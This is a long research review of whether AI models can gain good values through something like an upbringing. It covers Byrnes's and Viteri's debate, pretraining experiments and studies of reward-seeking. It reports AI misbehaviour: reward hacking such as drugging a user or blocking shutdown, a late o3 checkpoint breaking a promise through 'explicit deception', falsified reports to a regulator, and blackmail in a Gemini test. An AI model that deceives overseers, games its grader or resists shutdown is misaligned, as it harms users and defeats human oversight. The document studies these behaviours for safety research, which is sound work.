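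4. An AI doesn't have this machinery unless somebody builds it. A system that only wants to make paperclips would still want that after a happy childhood.
5. It is easier to program an AI to be kind than to program it to become kind if its parents are. Anyone who doesn't know how to do the easier thing can't do the harder one.

The argument is convincing against anyone who expects affection to instil values in an arbitrary program. It is weaker against Jilk and colleagues, because engineers can sometimes copy a mechanism without being able to specify what it will produce. If they copied the circuits that make children responsive to kindness, the AI might grow up to be kind even though they had never defined kindness.

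A reader pointed out in the comments that the claim about extra machinery also has an exception. An organism that can multiply any two numbers is probably simpler than one that can multiply any two except 6 and 13, so a general learner may pick up some conditional responses without a special mechanism for each. Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would have to program an AI's emotional reactions, but language models have since learned to produce sulking, gratitude and resentment from text.

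The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, repeats the objection for modern systems. The main historical example in its *Can't we just train it to act like a human?* is the Soviet attempt to create a perfectly selfless "New Soviet Man". The supplement attributes the attempt's failure to human nature being less malleable than the Soviets thought.

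This example applies only partly to AI. The Soviet state could change schools and posters but couldn't edit anyone's brain, whereas a developer can adjust every parameter in a network and start again if the result is bad. An AI may therefore be much easier to mould than a person. That would help developers who knew what to aim for, but it would also make mistakes more serious, since an AI would have no human nature to counteract them.

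### What the machinery might do

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes learning about people from caring about them. His example is seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queueing leads to ice cream, and will queue if it wants some. Most people also feel a slight urge to copy Ahmed because they want to fit in, and a stronger one if they admire him. Understanding other people's feelings, which hunters and soldiers also use to kill, doesn't create this urge.

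An article in the magazine Asterisk explains Byrnes's theory of where the pull comes from. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex and starts out knowing almost nothing, and a *steering subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem and is mostly fixed at birth. The steering subsystem trains the learning subsystem with rewards, some for food and warmth and others for play, imitation and social bonds.

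Young songbirds show how such rewards depend on a teacher. A bird memorises an older bird's song, then practises it thousands of times. Certain neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered song or further from it. The bird needs a tutor to give it a song to copy and the inborn reward to give it a reason to practise.

Human social life is harder to explain, because people feel shame in front of a respected colleague and no gene can contain the concept "respected colleague". Byrnes proposes that some circuits learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He thinks laughter, for example, begins as an inborn response to slight danger in a safe setting, such as tickling. A circuit that predicts laughter keeps the connections that improve its predictions and weakens the rest. As the child learns about more complicated situations, the circuit connects laughter to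 jokes and awkward moments. Shame could come to depend on learned ideas in a similar way.

Neuroscientists have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that influence loneliness and social contact. This fits the theory, but many of the theory's details are untested, and anyone who wants to copy the machinery would need them. This gap in knowledge is the best support for Yudkowsky's claim that building the machinery is the hard part.

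### Wolves, chimpanzees and difficult pupils

People who raise wolves or chimpanzees at home sometimes give them as much attention as they would give a human infant. Byrnes remarks that the stories often end with somebody losing a limb. These stories show that the same home can produce very different adults in different species, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens, because violent cases are more memorable than peaceful ones.

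A wolf also differs from an AI in its inherited fears and appetites, which may conflict with what the family wants. An AI might have no such drives, or might have acquired others in training. A language model can also follow an explanation of why biting is wrong, which a wolf can't. Dogs are a more hopeful comparison. After many generations of breeding from wolves, they usually live safely with people, though a badly treated dog can still be dangerous. Their history suggests that changing the inborn drives and then providing a good home can make an animal safe to live with when the home alone doesn't.

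Byrnes also mentions raising a rock in a loving family. The rock shows only that surroundings aren't sufficient for every object, which nobody disputes.

Byrnes gives a human example that is closer to the worry about AI. He describes psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths, people who lack normal concern for others, to care about other people's welfare. He says the lessons mainly made them better at faking empathy. The sociopaths understood everything they were told, so a lack of intelligence or language can't explain the failure. Byrnes's source is a popular book, and the failure of one kind of therapy doesn't prove that nothing could work. But the example shows how a capable pupil could seem to learn kindness while learning something else, such as how to fake it.

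### Suitable drives and suitable experience

Byrnes stands between Yudkowsky and people who would rely on a loving home alone. He thinks suitable social drives and suitable life experience could together produce an AGI that cares about people, but that neither would be enough by itself. He agrees with Jilk and colleagues that the first job is to understand the drives.

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers copying two human social drives into AI. *Sympathy reward* makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. *Approval reward* makes people enjoy thinking that someone they like or admire has a good opinion of them, and over time it develops into pride and a self-image. The paper would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or pick fights.

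Sympathy alone could be disastrous, since the surest way to maximise pleasure might be to strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes hopes that approval reward would restrain the system by making it proud of being honest and of respecting what people want. But a system that wants approval may instead learn to seem honest, which is easier because people react to how the system comes across and often never find out whether it told the truth. A very powerful system could also get approval by brainwashing people.

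People, too, may behave well partly because others could catch them. Byrnes is undecided about whether human honesty would survive in a system that knew nobody could catch it. He thinks pride in being truthful might last if it grew out of a basic dislike of confusion, as he believes his own did. He currently prefers this type of AI to the alternatives, though he expects the plan to fail.

An upbringing would matter in this scheme. Byrnes thinks an AI could develop sympathy by watching videos of people, but would need live conversation to develop a concern for their approval. Unlike parents of teenagers, developers could choose whom the AI admired.

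His analysis weakens Jilk's argument from familiarity. If an AGI resembled people in every respect, developers could predict its behaviour by looking at people. But it probably wouldn't grow up in a human body or community, its copied drives would be incomplete, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons. Developers would then need a theory of how drives and experience combine to form values, and no such theory exists. One of Jilk's co-authors has since abandoned the 2017 approach as inadequate, partly because human drives are so hard to copy. He adds that people with normal drives have taken part in slavery and genocide, so even a perfect copy might not be safe.

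### Whether early lessons would last

Parents can often shape a child's behaviour while the child lives at home, but a child who later moves to a distant city may find that other habits and beliefs suit life there better. Byrnes likewise expects that if an AGI never stops learning, its behaviour will eventually fit its drives and its surroundings, whatever its developers taught it at the start. He therefore suggests, as a first approximation, mostly ignoring the childhood environment.

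Even an excellent upbringing could leave almost no trace if the world a system enters rewards different behaviour. Suppose a system leaves its upbringing with an honesty score of 10, and the world it enters rewards a score of 2. If the score moves 1 per cent of the remaining way towards 2 each day, it falls to 7.9 after 30 days, 4.9 after 100 days and 2.2 after a year.

Byrnes argues against relying on this approximation because a system might do something irreversible while its early values still guided it, or might lock those values in. In the example, a system that rewrote its own code on day 30 to prevent further change would stay at 7.9 permanently. An alcoholic who takes a drug that makes drinking unpleasant does something similar, in effect changing the rewards to protect a value. An AI could do this more thoroughly, because code is easier to alter than a brain.

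Human evidence also suggests that childhood can have lasting effects. People raised in very different cultures have different ideas of a good life, and severe neglect, as in Romanian orphanages, does serious harm. An AI's early experience could be further from a normal childhood than any of these upbringings.

Advocates of an upbringing disagree about whether values should be locked in. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts towards people. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) argues that a machine must be a child before it can be a mother, meaning that it should learn to care and then keep that disposition even when its own reward favours something else. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) instead proposes starting with strong guidance and gradually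 handing over decisions, beginning in limited areas, until the system acts on values of its own. Gopnik likewise wants the young to be able to reject what they inherit.

Byrnes finds it unacceptable either to fix some of an AI's values or to leave them all open. If developers don't fix any, they can't predict what the system will want after new technologies and ideas have changed its world. If they do fix some, they rule out moral progress, and a rule written for today's world may make no sense later. Human parents face a milder version of this dilemma, because a child who turns out badly can't usually take control of everything.

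### Human values from human text

The objection from inborn machinery assumes that a system needs something like human drives to respond in human-like ways. Scott Viteri, an alignment researcher, thinks training data could produce those responses. In *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, he argues that for a sufficiently capable AI, the data and training procedure matter more than the hardware and the learning algorithm. He points out that the best way to predict what a language model will say about ancient Rome is to read about ancient Rome, not to inspect the network. He concludes that alignment researchers should try "to be good parents".

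Viteri also argues that competence favours good values. Image-recognition networks tend to develop the same detectors for curves because those detectors work, and he expects something similar for values. Octopuses would have to learn to cooperate on a huge scale before they could build computer chips, and he thinks that would give them reasonably human values. This part of his case is weak, since he admits that a civilisation devoted to paperclips might also cooperate very well internally. He also expects an AI to become clever before it becomes wise, and says it might kill people in its "teenage years" and regret it later, so he doesn't think researchers can simply wait for good values to emerge.

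Byrnes challenged him at length in the comments. He imagined putting a video camera in the child's place and training a model to predict each next frame of family life. The model would learn to predict what the mother says, so when she began "How are", it would finish her question. It would also have no reason to say "I'm hungry" when its own supplies ran low. Later he imagined a chess program that wanders around the family's house until it finds a board, then plays itself for ten years and learns only chess, despite living in the same home as a child.

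Viteri replied that he was thinking of more capable systems, trained in a way that kept their observations separate from their actions. In one version, models would exchange messages while learning from different texts. A dishonest model would lose access to what the others had learned, so it would have a reason to tell the truth. Byrnes objected that any model pretrained on the internet had already learned by imitating people, which isn't how a child starts. Children can even create a grammatical language that nobody around them speaks, as deaf children in Nicaragua did.

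Byrnes then asked about an AI that was an exact copy of a sociopath's brain and was raised in a loving family. Viteri agreed that it would become a sociopath. He then claimed only that nurture matters more than nature above some level of competence, which he did not specify. Byrnes answered that cruel people can be extremely competent, citing Hitler and the physicist William Shockley. Viteri acknowledged that his theory was hard to test.

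Byrnes also cited twin and adoption studies as evidence that ordinary differences in parenting have little effect on adult personality. Those studies compare people who mostly had similar upbringings, so they can't show what would happen if a developer changed a learner's experience completely.

The two men disagree less about today's language models than it seems from their argument. In his 2025 essay, Byrnes accepts that these models generally inherit their behaviour from people. Pretraining turns observations directly into actions, so a model that sees a word in some context becomes more likely to write that word in the same context. Human brains don't work this way, since hearing a sentence doesn't move the listener's mouth. Byrnes therefore takes a chatbot's apparent niceness as some evidence of real niceness, with caveats about unfamiliar situations and heavier use of reinforcement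 learning.

The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book is less willing to do so, and compares an AI that imitates human traits to one that imitates a drunk without becoming drunk. The comparison is only partly apt, because drunkenness is a state of the body, while honesty consists largely of what someone does. A system that behaved honestly in every situation would therefore have most of what people want from honesty, but it is hard to know whether the imitation would continue when lying became advantageous.

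Much of the dispute therefore comes from imagining different systems, as the table shows.

| Learner | What could turn kind treatment into kindness | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Human child | Inborn social drives | Usually some real concern for others |
| Chess program in a family home | Nothing | Better chess |
| Language model trained on human text | Patterns of human response learned from the text | Human-like responses, at least in familiar situations |
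| Brain-like AI without social drives | Nothing | Good behaviour when it pays |
| Brain-like AI with copied social drives | Rewards for sympathy and approval | Unknown |

Viteri and Byrnes still disagree about two factual questions. Viteri thinks competition will eventually weed out antisocial minds, and Byrnes doesn't. Byrnes also expects brain-like systems that learn mainly by reward to overtake language models. According to the Asterisk article, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to contribute to AI safety if language models turn out to be sufficient.

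Training a model on human text wouldn't guarantee good values, because the text describes both people who return kindness and people who repay it with fraud. A model may learn both responses, and later training can favour either. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) proposes building values in from the start of training instead of adding them afterwards, and researchers have begun to test this idea.

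### A reward for good character

Some people reject an upbringing because nobody can specify the inborn drives it would require, but training by reward may face a similar problem. Byrnes's 2025 essay, a reply to Silver and Sutton, argues that nobody can yet specify a reward for good character.

Their fitness agent, for instance, would earn its reward from heart rate, sleep and steps. Suppose it gets one point for every 1,000 steps on the user's tracker. The agent would earn 12 points by persuading the user to walk 12,000 steps, but about 259 points a day by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker that registers three steps a second. It could also raise the sleep score by drugging the user, and protect both scores by stopping the user from switching it off. Such tricks are known as reward hacking, and a more capable agent would find more of them.

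Silver answers that people's feedback would correct the reward once the agent began to cause distress. Byrnes replies that approval is also a measurement, and that a powerful agent could raise it by threatening or manipulating people. He compares choosing among a hundred flawed measurements to choosing a spot in a "100-dimensional snake pit".

One reasonable reply is that a young system that tried to threaten people would be too weak to succeed and would get bad marks for trying, so it might acquire decent values before it had the power to coerce anyone. This argument for a protected period like childhood works only if the system learns that threats are wrong. But the same marks would also teach it not to make threats while people can still punish them.

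Even a perfect reward function might not produce the intended values, because an agent plans with its learned sense of what is good, which can differ from the reward. For example, some people refuse to try an addictive drug, even though it would be rewarding, because they have learned to dread addiction. Their learned value is better than the reward, but an AI's could be worse, a kind of failure that AI researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. If the agent's plan includes copying itself elsewhere or rewriting its reward function, correcting it afterwards would be too late.

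Developers currently deal with both problems by trial and error. They train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working, and producing impressive and profitable systems, until an agent is good enough at planning to hide its intentions from the people who would switch it off. That prediction is speculative, and it concerns agents whose behaviour comes mostly from reward rather than from human text. He doesn't claim the problem is insoluble. Human brains contain some reward function that makes compassion feel worthwhile to most people, and he is trying to work out what it is.

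If he succeeded, developers would still have to build the result into an AI as a reward function. At least for brain-like systems, an upbringing and training by reward therefore both need a reward function that is still missing. Caregivers can provide experience, but something has to make their approval or suffering matter to the learner.

Competence is easier to instil than good values because developers can check it. A callous system and a kind one could write the same working program and earn the same score, so developers can't tell from the score which one they have built. Byrnes expects teams that skip the caregivers to finish sooner, and they may well have the more capable system. That advantage would decide which approach companies adopt, but neither it nor the expense of an upbringing is evidence that a system has good values.

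## Experiments on early value training and on the side effects of reward

If a language model can learn human responses from text, as Viteri argued, a developer could try to give it a childhood by changing its training text. *From Model Training to Model Raising*, by Roland Aydin and four colleagues (June 2025), proposes changing the entire pretraining corpus for this purpose. A caregiver would not have to talk to the model. Developers would also not have to build in a child's inborn drives, because the text would show how a well-raised person responds.

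### A childhood written into the training text

Aydin and colleagues object to building a model's abilities first and dealing with its values afterwards, which they compare to "putting lipstick on a pig". Ordinary pretraining text comes from a huge number of authors, and a model learns to imitate any of them. Post-training then has to favour one decent character over all the others, and people can often undo that with a cunning prompt. The proposal would change the corpus in five ways:

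1. A single "I" would read everything. Instead of the bare text of *Moby Dick*, the model would train on "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*", followed by the novel.
2. Facts would arrive as experiences. A kind grandfather would explain forestry and talk about caring for the land, where today's models get an encyclopedia entry.
3. The "I" would talk with teachers, friends and relatives, in scripted dialogues that the model learns to predict.
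4. Lessons would go from simple to complex. For honesty, the model would start with definitions, go on to historical cases of corruption, and end with dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law.
5. The text would express the developer's values from the first token onwards.

Aydin and colleagues expect the "I" to tie the model's knowledge, skills and values together, so that it would be harder to use the skills against the values. They ran no experiments. Their best-known example puts a sentence about reading *Moby Dick* at the start of the book, but developers usually cut long texts into pieces for training. *Moby Dick* would fill more than a hundred pieces of 2,048 tokens, the size Elgaar and Amiri used, and the opening sentence would appear only in the first. A developer would have to work the "I" into every piece. The fourth change also relies on ordering lessons from simple to complex,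 which hasn't reliably made models more competent, though it might still affect their values.

Aydin and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks to their proposal. Developers would have to choose a set of values before training began, and nobody knows how to write one down precisely. Aydin and colleagues reply that the training text could convey values without a formal list, just as children can become decent people without being able to recite any rules. A model with built-in values would also be harder to adapt to different products. The proposal also requires rewriting an enormous corpus. Only existing language models could do that much writing, so the new model would learn its values from models with the kind of superficial alignment that Aydin and colleagues criticise. They think this is safe because nobody would be trying to manipulate those models during the rewriting.

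However, a teacher can pass on faults even if nobody has manipulated it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated odd behaviour in a version of Google's Gemini that had learned from example answers but not from reward. It was sometimes confused about the date, and it resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both faults largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the faults, but leaving those prompts out did not. The teacher wrote only examples for post-training, not a whole corpus. A student that got all its text from one teacher would have even more opportunity to inherit unnoticed faults.

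### Reading about well-behaved AI

In 2023 Tomasz Korbak and colleagues had already used human preferences in pretraining small models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models with about 100 million parameters, the method produced less toxic text than fine-tuning did. That supports starting early, but only for one narrow aspect of good behaviour, since a model that avoids insults can still lie.

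*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the broader idea that a language model may learn from its training text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way when told it is an AI. That text contains a lot of writing about AI, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about AI systems that deceive their makers.

They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text per model. The first model got ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. The third and fourth got ordinary text plus stories, news articles, lectures and other documents that language models had written about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI behaved badly in the third model's documents and well in the fourth's. These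 added documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text.

The main test had 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from the people checking it. Tice and colleagues drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar material, and wrote the added documents about situations like those in the questions. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no matching documents for those. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

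| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did much more than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest this is because the AI in the good documents often considers doing something harmful, decides against it and explains why. The model that had read hardly anything about AI had never come across such a choice.

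Bad examples had a weaker effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. After post-training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. So the experiment gives only mixed support to the worry that stories about evil AI make AI evil, although removing most discussion of AI did help.

The benefit of good examples persisted after post-training, in which all four models learned from 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples. Post-training made the model with good examples very slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples dealt mostly with misuse by people, such as requests for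 dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI.

Tice and colleagues describe the loss of ability as minimal. Across seven tests, the average score fell from 49 per cent with ordinary text to 45 per cent with good examples throughout training. But some scores fell further. Scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense in which guessing gives 50 per cent, fell from 66 to 55, and those on a set of easy science questions fell from 85 to 74. Each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train, so the researchers trained only one of each kind and can't say how much of the decline was due to chance.

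There are better reasons for caution about the values themselves. Picking the good option in a multiple-choice question is much easier than behaving well during a long task, and these models weren't capable enough to be tested on long tasks. The post-training included no reinforcement learning. Good examples also didn't protect the models from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes a model behave badly in general.

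The experiment supports Aydin and colleagues' claim that pretraining text can shape a model's values, but it doesn't test the other parts of their proposal. The added documents were mostly about AI systems rather than a first-person narrator's life, and they weren't ordered like a child's lessons.

### Harmful text with a warning attached

Parents can protect a child from something dangerous by not mentioning it or by explaining the danger. Sam and colleagues compared these approaches by training models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Training started with text that a filter had judged safe, and they varied when they began adding harmful web text that another model had rewritten. The rewritten passages kept the facts but explained why acting on them would be wrong or risky. The most harmful passages became conversations in which someone asks for dangerous help and gets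 a refusal with reasons.

In one version of the experiment, the harmful text also had a special marker scattered through it, like a warning label. This allowed a cautious way of generating answers, in which the model drafts several continuations at once and the program discards those that seem most likely to lead to the marker.

The explanations began at the start of pretraining, after 20 per cent of it, or after 60 per cent, or were left out entirely. Sam and colleagues measured how often each model complied with harmful requests. They repeated the test after ordinary post-training, and again after extra training on mathematics problems, because even harmless training can weaken a model's good behaviour. They also tried strings of characters that an algorithm had optimised to make each model comply.

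| Test | Safest starting point, ordinary generation | Safest starting point, cautious generation |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | The start |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | The start |
| After extra training on mathematics | About 20% | The start |
| Against optimised strings | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

With ordinary generation, the model that never saw the explanations was the least safe right after pretraining. Like the results of Tice and colleagues, this finding counts against relying on a sheltered upbringing. A model that has learned nothing about a danger may also not have learned when to refuse.

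The explanations did not obviously reduce the models' ability. Average scores on seven tests were 37.2 per cent when the explanations began at the start of pretraining, 36.7 when they began 20 per cent of the way through, 35.6 when they began 60 per cent of the way through and 36.1 when they were never used. Starting early also made the models slightly more willing to answer harmless requests.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need to learn general language and facts before it can make much sense of a warning. If the warnings start too soon, the model may learn shallow rules that later training can easily remove. The cautious method, by contrast, depends on a strong connection between the marker and harmful text, which the model has more time to learn if the method is used from the beginning of training.

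### Early lessons against late ones

The experiment with warnings varied both when the explanations began and how much of them a model got. A model that began them after 20 per cent of pretraining got only about four-fifths as much as one that began at the start, and a model that began after 60 per cent got about two-fifths as much. Because more explanation didn't consistently make a model safer, Sam and colleagues conclude that timing matters as well as quantity. But their results could also be due to a moderate amount working better than a large or small one, whenever the model gets it.

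Tice and colleagues also varied when the model saw the good examples, and their results favour showing them late, at least when judged by the data used and the ability lost. One model got good examples throughout its training, about 5.5 billion tokens of them. Another finished its ordinary training first and then got half a billion tokens of them, mixed with an equal amount of earlier text. After post-training, the first chose the bad option 13.2 per cent of the time and the second 15.2 per cent. The first used 11 times as many tokens of good examples to do 2 percentage points better, and it lost more ability on average.

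They also gave the same half-billion-token mixture to two models at different times, one during roughly the last 9 per cent of training and the other during about the last 1 per cent. Before post-training, later examples tended to have larger effects, whether they were good or bad. This fits the tendency of models to retain what they were trained on last. However, both models received the mixture late, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a model received it at the very beginning.

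Aydin and colleagues worry that by the end of pretraining it may be too late for deep alignment. Late examples worked, which is evidence against that if choosing good options on a test counts as alignment. Early values may still be harder to remove. Tice and colleagues cite research by Ji and colleagues in which models resisted further training and tended to return to what they had learned in pretraining. Korbak's result also favours pretraining over fine-tuning. But none of these experiments gave two models equal amounts of the same material, one at the start of pretraining and one at the end, and then put both through the same post-training. That would be the fairest test of whether values work better when a model learns them early.

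Until somebody does it, a developer has little reason to rebuild a corpus around early values, because training a finished model on another half a billion tokens is far easier. Tice and colleagues generated about 11 billion tokens for all their experiments. Replacing the 5.9 trillion tokens that trained Olmo 3 would take more than 500 times as much new text.

### Why the starting point might matter for reward

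Early values could still matter by affecting reinforcement learning. Geodesic, the research group behind the experiment with good examples, argues for studying a model's character just before heavy reinforcement learning begins. Its post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* uses a simple mathematical model to illustrate several effects of the starting point, including a "rich get richer" effect, in which behaviours that are more likely at the start are reinforced more often.

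A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a certain task a model solves the problem honestly in 30 per cent of attempts, cheats successfully in 10 per cent and fails in 60 per cent. The grader can't tell honest work from cheating, so both earn 1 point and failure earns 0. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each training step changes the model's preference for a strategy in proportion to

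how often it uses the strategy × (the strategy's reward − the average reward).

The average reward is 0.4, so the preference for honest work rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 units and the preference for cheating by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. If training continues in very small steps until failures have fallen to about 8 per cent, the model works honestly in 83 per cent of attempts and cheats in 9 per cent. Honest work was three times as common as cheating at first and is now nine times as common, although the grader rewarded both equally. If the model had started out cheating three times as often as it worked honestly, the same reward would have led it to cheat in most attempts.

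This is a good argument for teaching values before applying reward, but the lessons need not come at the start of pretraining. The example also assumes that honesty and cheating earn the same reward. If cheating succeeds more often, as it can on a hard task with a weak grader, reward may teach the model to cheat despite the earlier lessons. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that language models often learned to exploit loopholes in four specially designed games without being told to. The loopholes included a flawed measure of success and a chance to tamper with the reward.

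### What a model learns about its grader

As long as a grader rewards what the developers want, a score can't show whether a model is trying to please the grader or to do what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two motives apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, tested harmless matters of programming style first, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. The method has four steps:

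1. A language model writes thousands of false documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. They describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotes and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones.
2. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They train another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses double quotes.

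If the first copy uses double quotes much more often, the model is following its grader's preference over users'. Teaching it only about the grader wouldn't be enough, because it might infer that users like double quotes too and use them to please users. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so the model can't just be copying an example.

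The size of the effect is

ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)),

where p₁ is how often the model does something when it believes the grader prefers it, and p₂ is how often it does the same thing when it believes the grader prefers the opposite. A positive result means that the model leans towards the grader. The logarithms allow a fair comparison between habits that are rare and habits that are almost universal.

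Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run. The run aimed to improve ability and included no safety training, so these were not the o3 that customers used. In the documents they used, the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader in all three conflicts. When two of the other authorities conflicted with each other, the results changed much less across versions. This makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing whatever the documents told them.

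The researchers then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. One set of documents said the grader wants the task finished at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reversed this. The table shows how often each version broke its promise and the effect size calculated from those rates.

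| Version of o3 | Believes the grader wants the task finished | Believes the grader wants honesty | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, the late version worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its promise. It described its plan as "explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" and carried it out. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar difference between the early and late versions.

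The late version broke promises about as often before it read the documents as after, so the documents didn't teach it to do this. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9 per cent. This suggests that a well-designed grader can make a model behave well, but a model that keeps promises to satisfy a grader has no reason to keep them when it doesn't expect to be graded.

### How far the result can be trusted

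To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please. It had trouble with the model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that model's training, which was the least successful of the three.

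They also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained by reward to solve programming problems. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one choice of programming style, the average effect of beliefs about the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so the first model seems to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

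The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was weaker on some tasks than others. Training on false documents may also have changed the models in ways nobody checked for. The researchers had to adjust the method a great deal before it worked, so they warn that failing to find reward-seeking in a new model might only mean that the model hadn't absorbed the documents.

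*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on versions of Olmo 3 from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. The documents may not have worked as well on Olmo, or its reward training may not produce this motive. Either way, the method doesn't seem to detect concern for the grader in every model trained with reinforcement learning.

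However, signs of the same motive have appeared in other companies' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes. In these episodes, neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Being aware of a grader doesn't prove that a model wants to please it, but the finding means that reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it does.

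### Whether varied training makes it worse

Developers buy or build thousands of different training environments because variety helps a model generalise. *Physics of RL*, which reasons from a simplified mathematical model of training, hypothesises that variety also makes reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts. Each environment has a local habit that earns reward only there, and the model initially uses it in 10 per cent of attempts. In another 1 per cent, the model thinks about what the grader will reward, which earns reward in every environment. With one environment, the model practises the local habit 1,000 times and thinking about the grader 100 times. If the attempts are split evenly across 100 environments, it practises each local habit only 10 times but still practises thinking about the grader 100 times.

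The two would be level at 10 environments, or at 100 if thinking about the grader were ten times rarer at the start. *Physics of RL* reports a similar relationship in its simplified model. Enough variety in the environments can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, however rare it is at first.

But doing what the user asked, which the example leaves out, also earns reward in nearly every environment with a good grader, so variety should favour it too. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. Variety would then be most dangerous in a large collection of environments that nobody had checked carefully, and language models can now build such environments for a dollar or less each.

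Settling the question will take measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it to test arguments like this one.

### Teaching principles and traits

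Commercial developers have borrowed a more modest idea from education. They write down how a model should behave and use that text to train it. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that Anthropic published a "constitution" for Claude in May 2023, drawing on the United Nations' declaration of human rights, Apple's terms of service and Anthropic's own research. Anthropic used the principles to generate training data, not to describe how the finished model would behave.

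In 2024 Anthropic added "character training" to the post-training of Claude 3, and researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour. This resembles moral education more than a childhood, since the model has already been trained on most of the text it will ever learn from. In its description of the procedure, Anthropic didn't report how much good it did.

The two pretraining experiments provide some evidence that explained principles can help. The documents about well-behaved AI gave reasons for avoiding the harmful option, the rewritten web text explained why certain actions were dangerous, and both improved the models' behaviour. But neither experiment included a version with the same good behaviour and no reasons, so they don't show whether the explanations contributed to the improvement.

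OpenAI tested a different method, which rewards good traits directly. Its researchers wrote realistic conversations about health, education, science, law and other subjects, each putting pressure on a trait such as honesty, fairness, openness to correction or concern for people's welfare. A model trained by reward on these conversations did better than a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computation, on over 80 per cent of more than 50 separate tests of alignment and good behaviour.

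Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to repeat OpenAI's result in *Beneficial Trait RL*, using their own training data because OpenAI hadn't released its data. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of 512 attempts each. The model improved on subjects it hadn't trained on and on general alignment tests, and it became harder to corrupt with requests to play a bad character. Two newer models from other developers improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their data wasn't good enough for those models, or that the models had less room to improve.

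So reward can teach a model good behaviour that extends beyond the conversations it practised on, without a long upbringing. Samyani and Jozdien's run used 51,200 attempts, fewer than the roughly 90,000 that Morris and colleagues used to improve a model's arithmetic.

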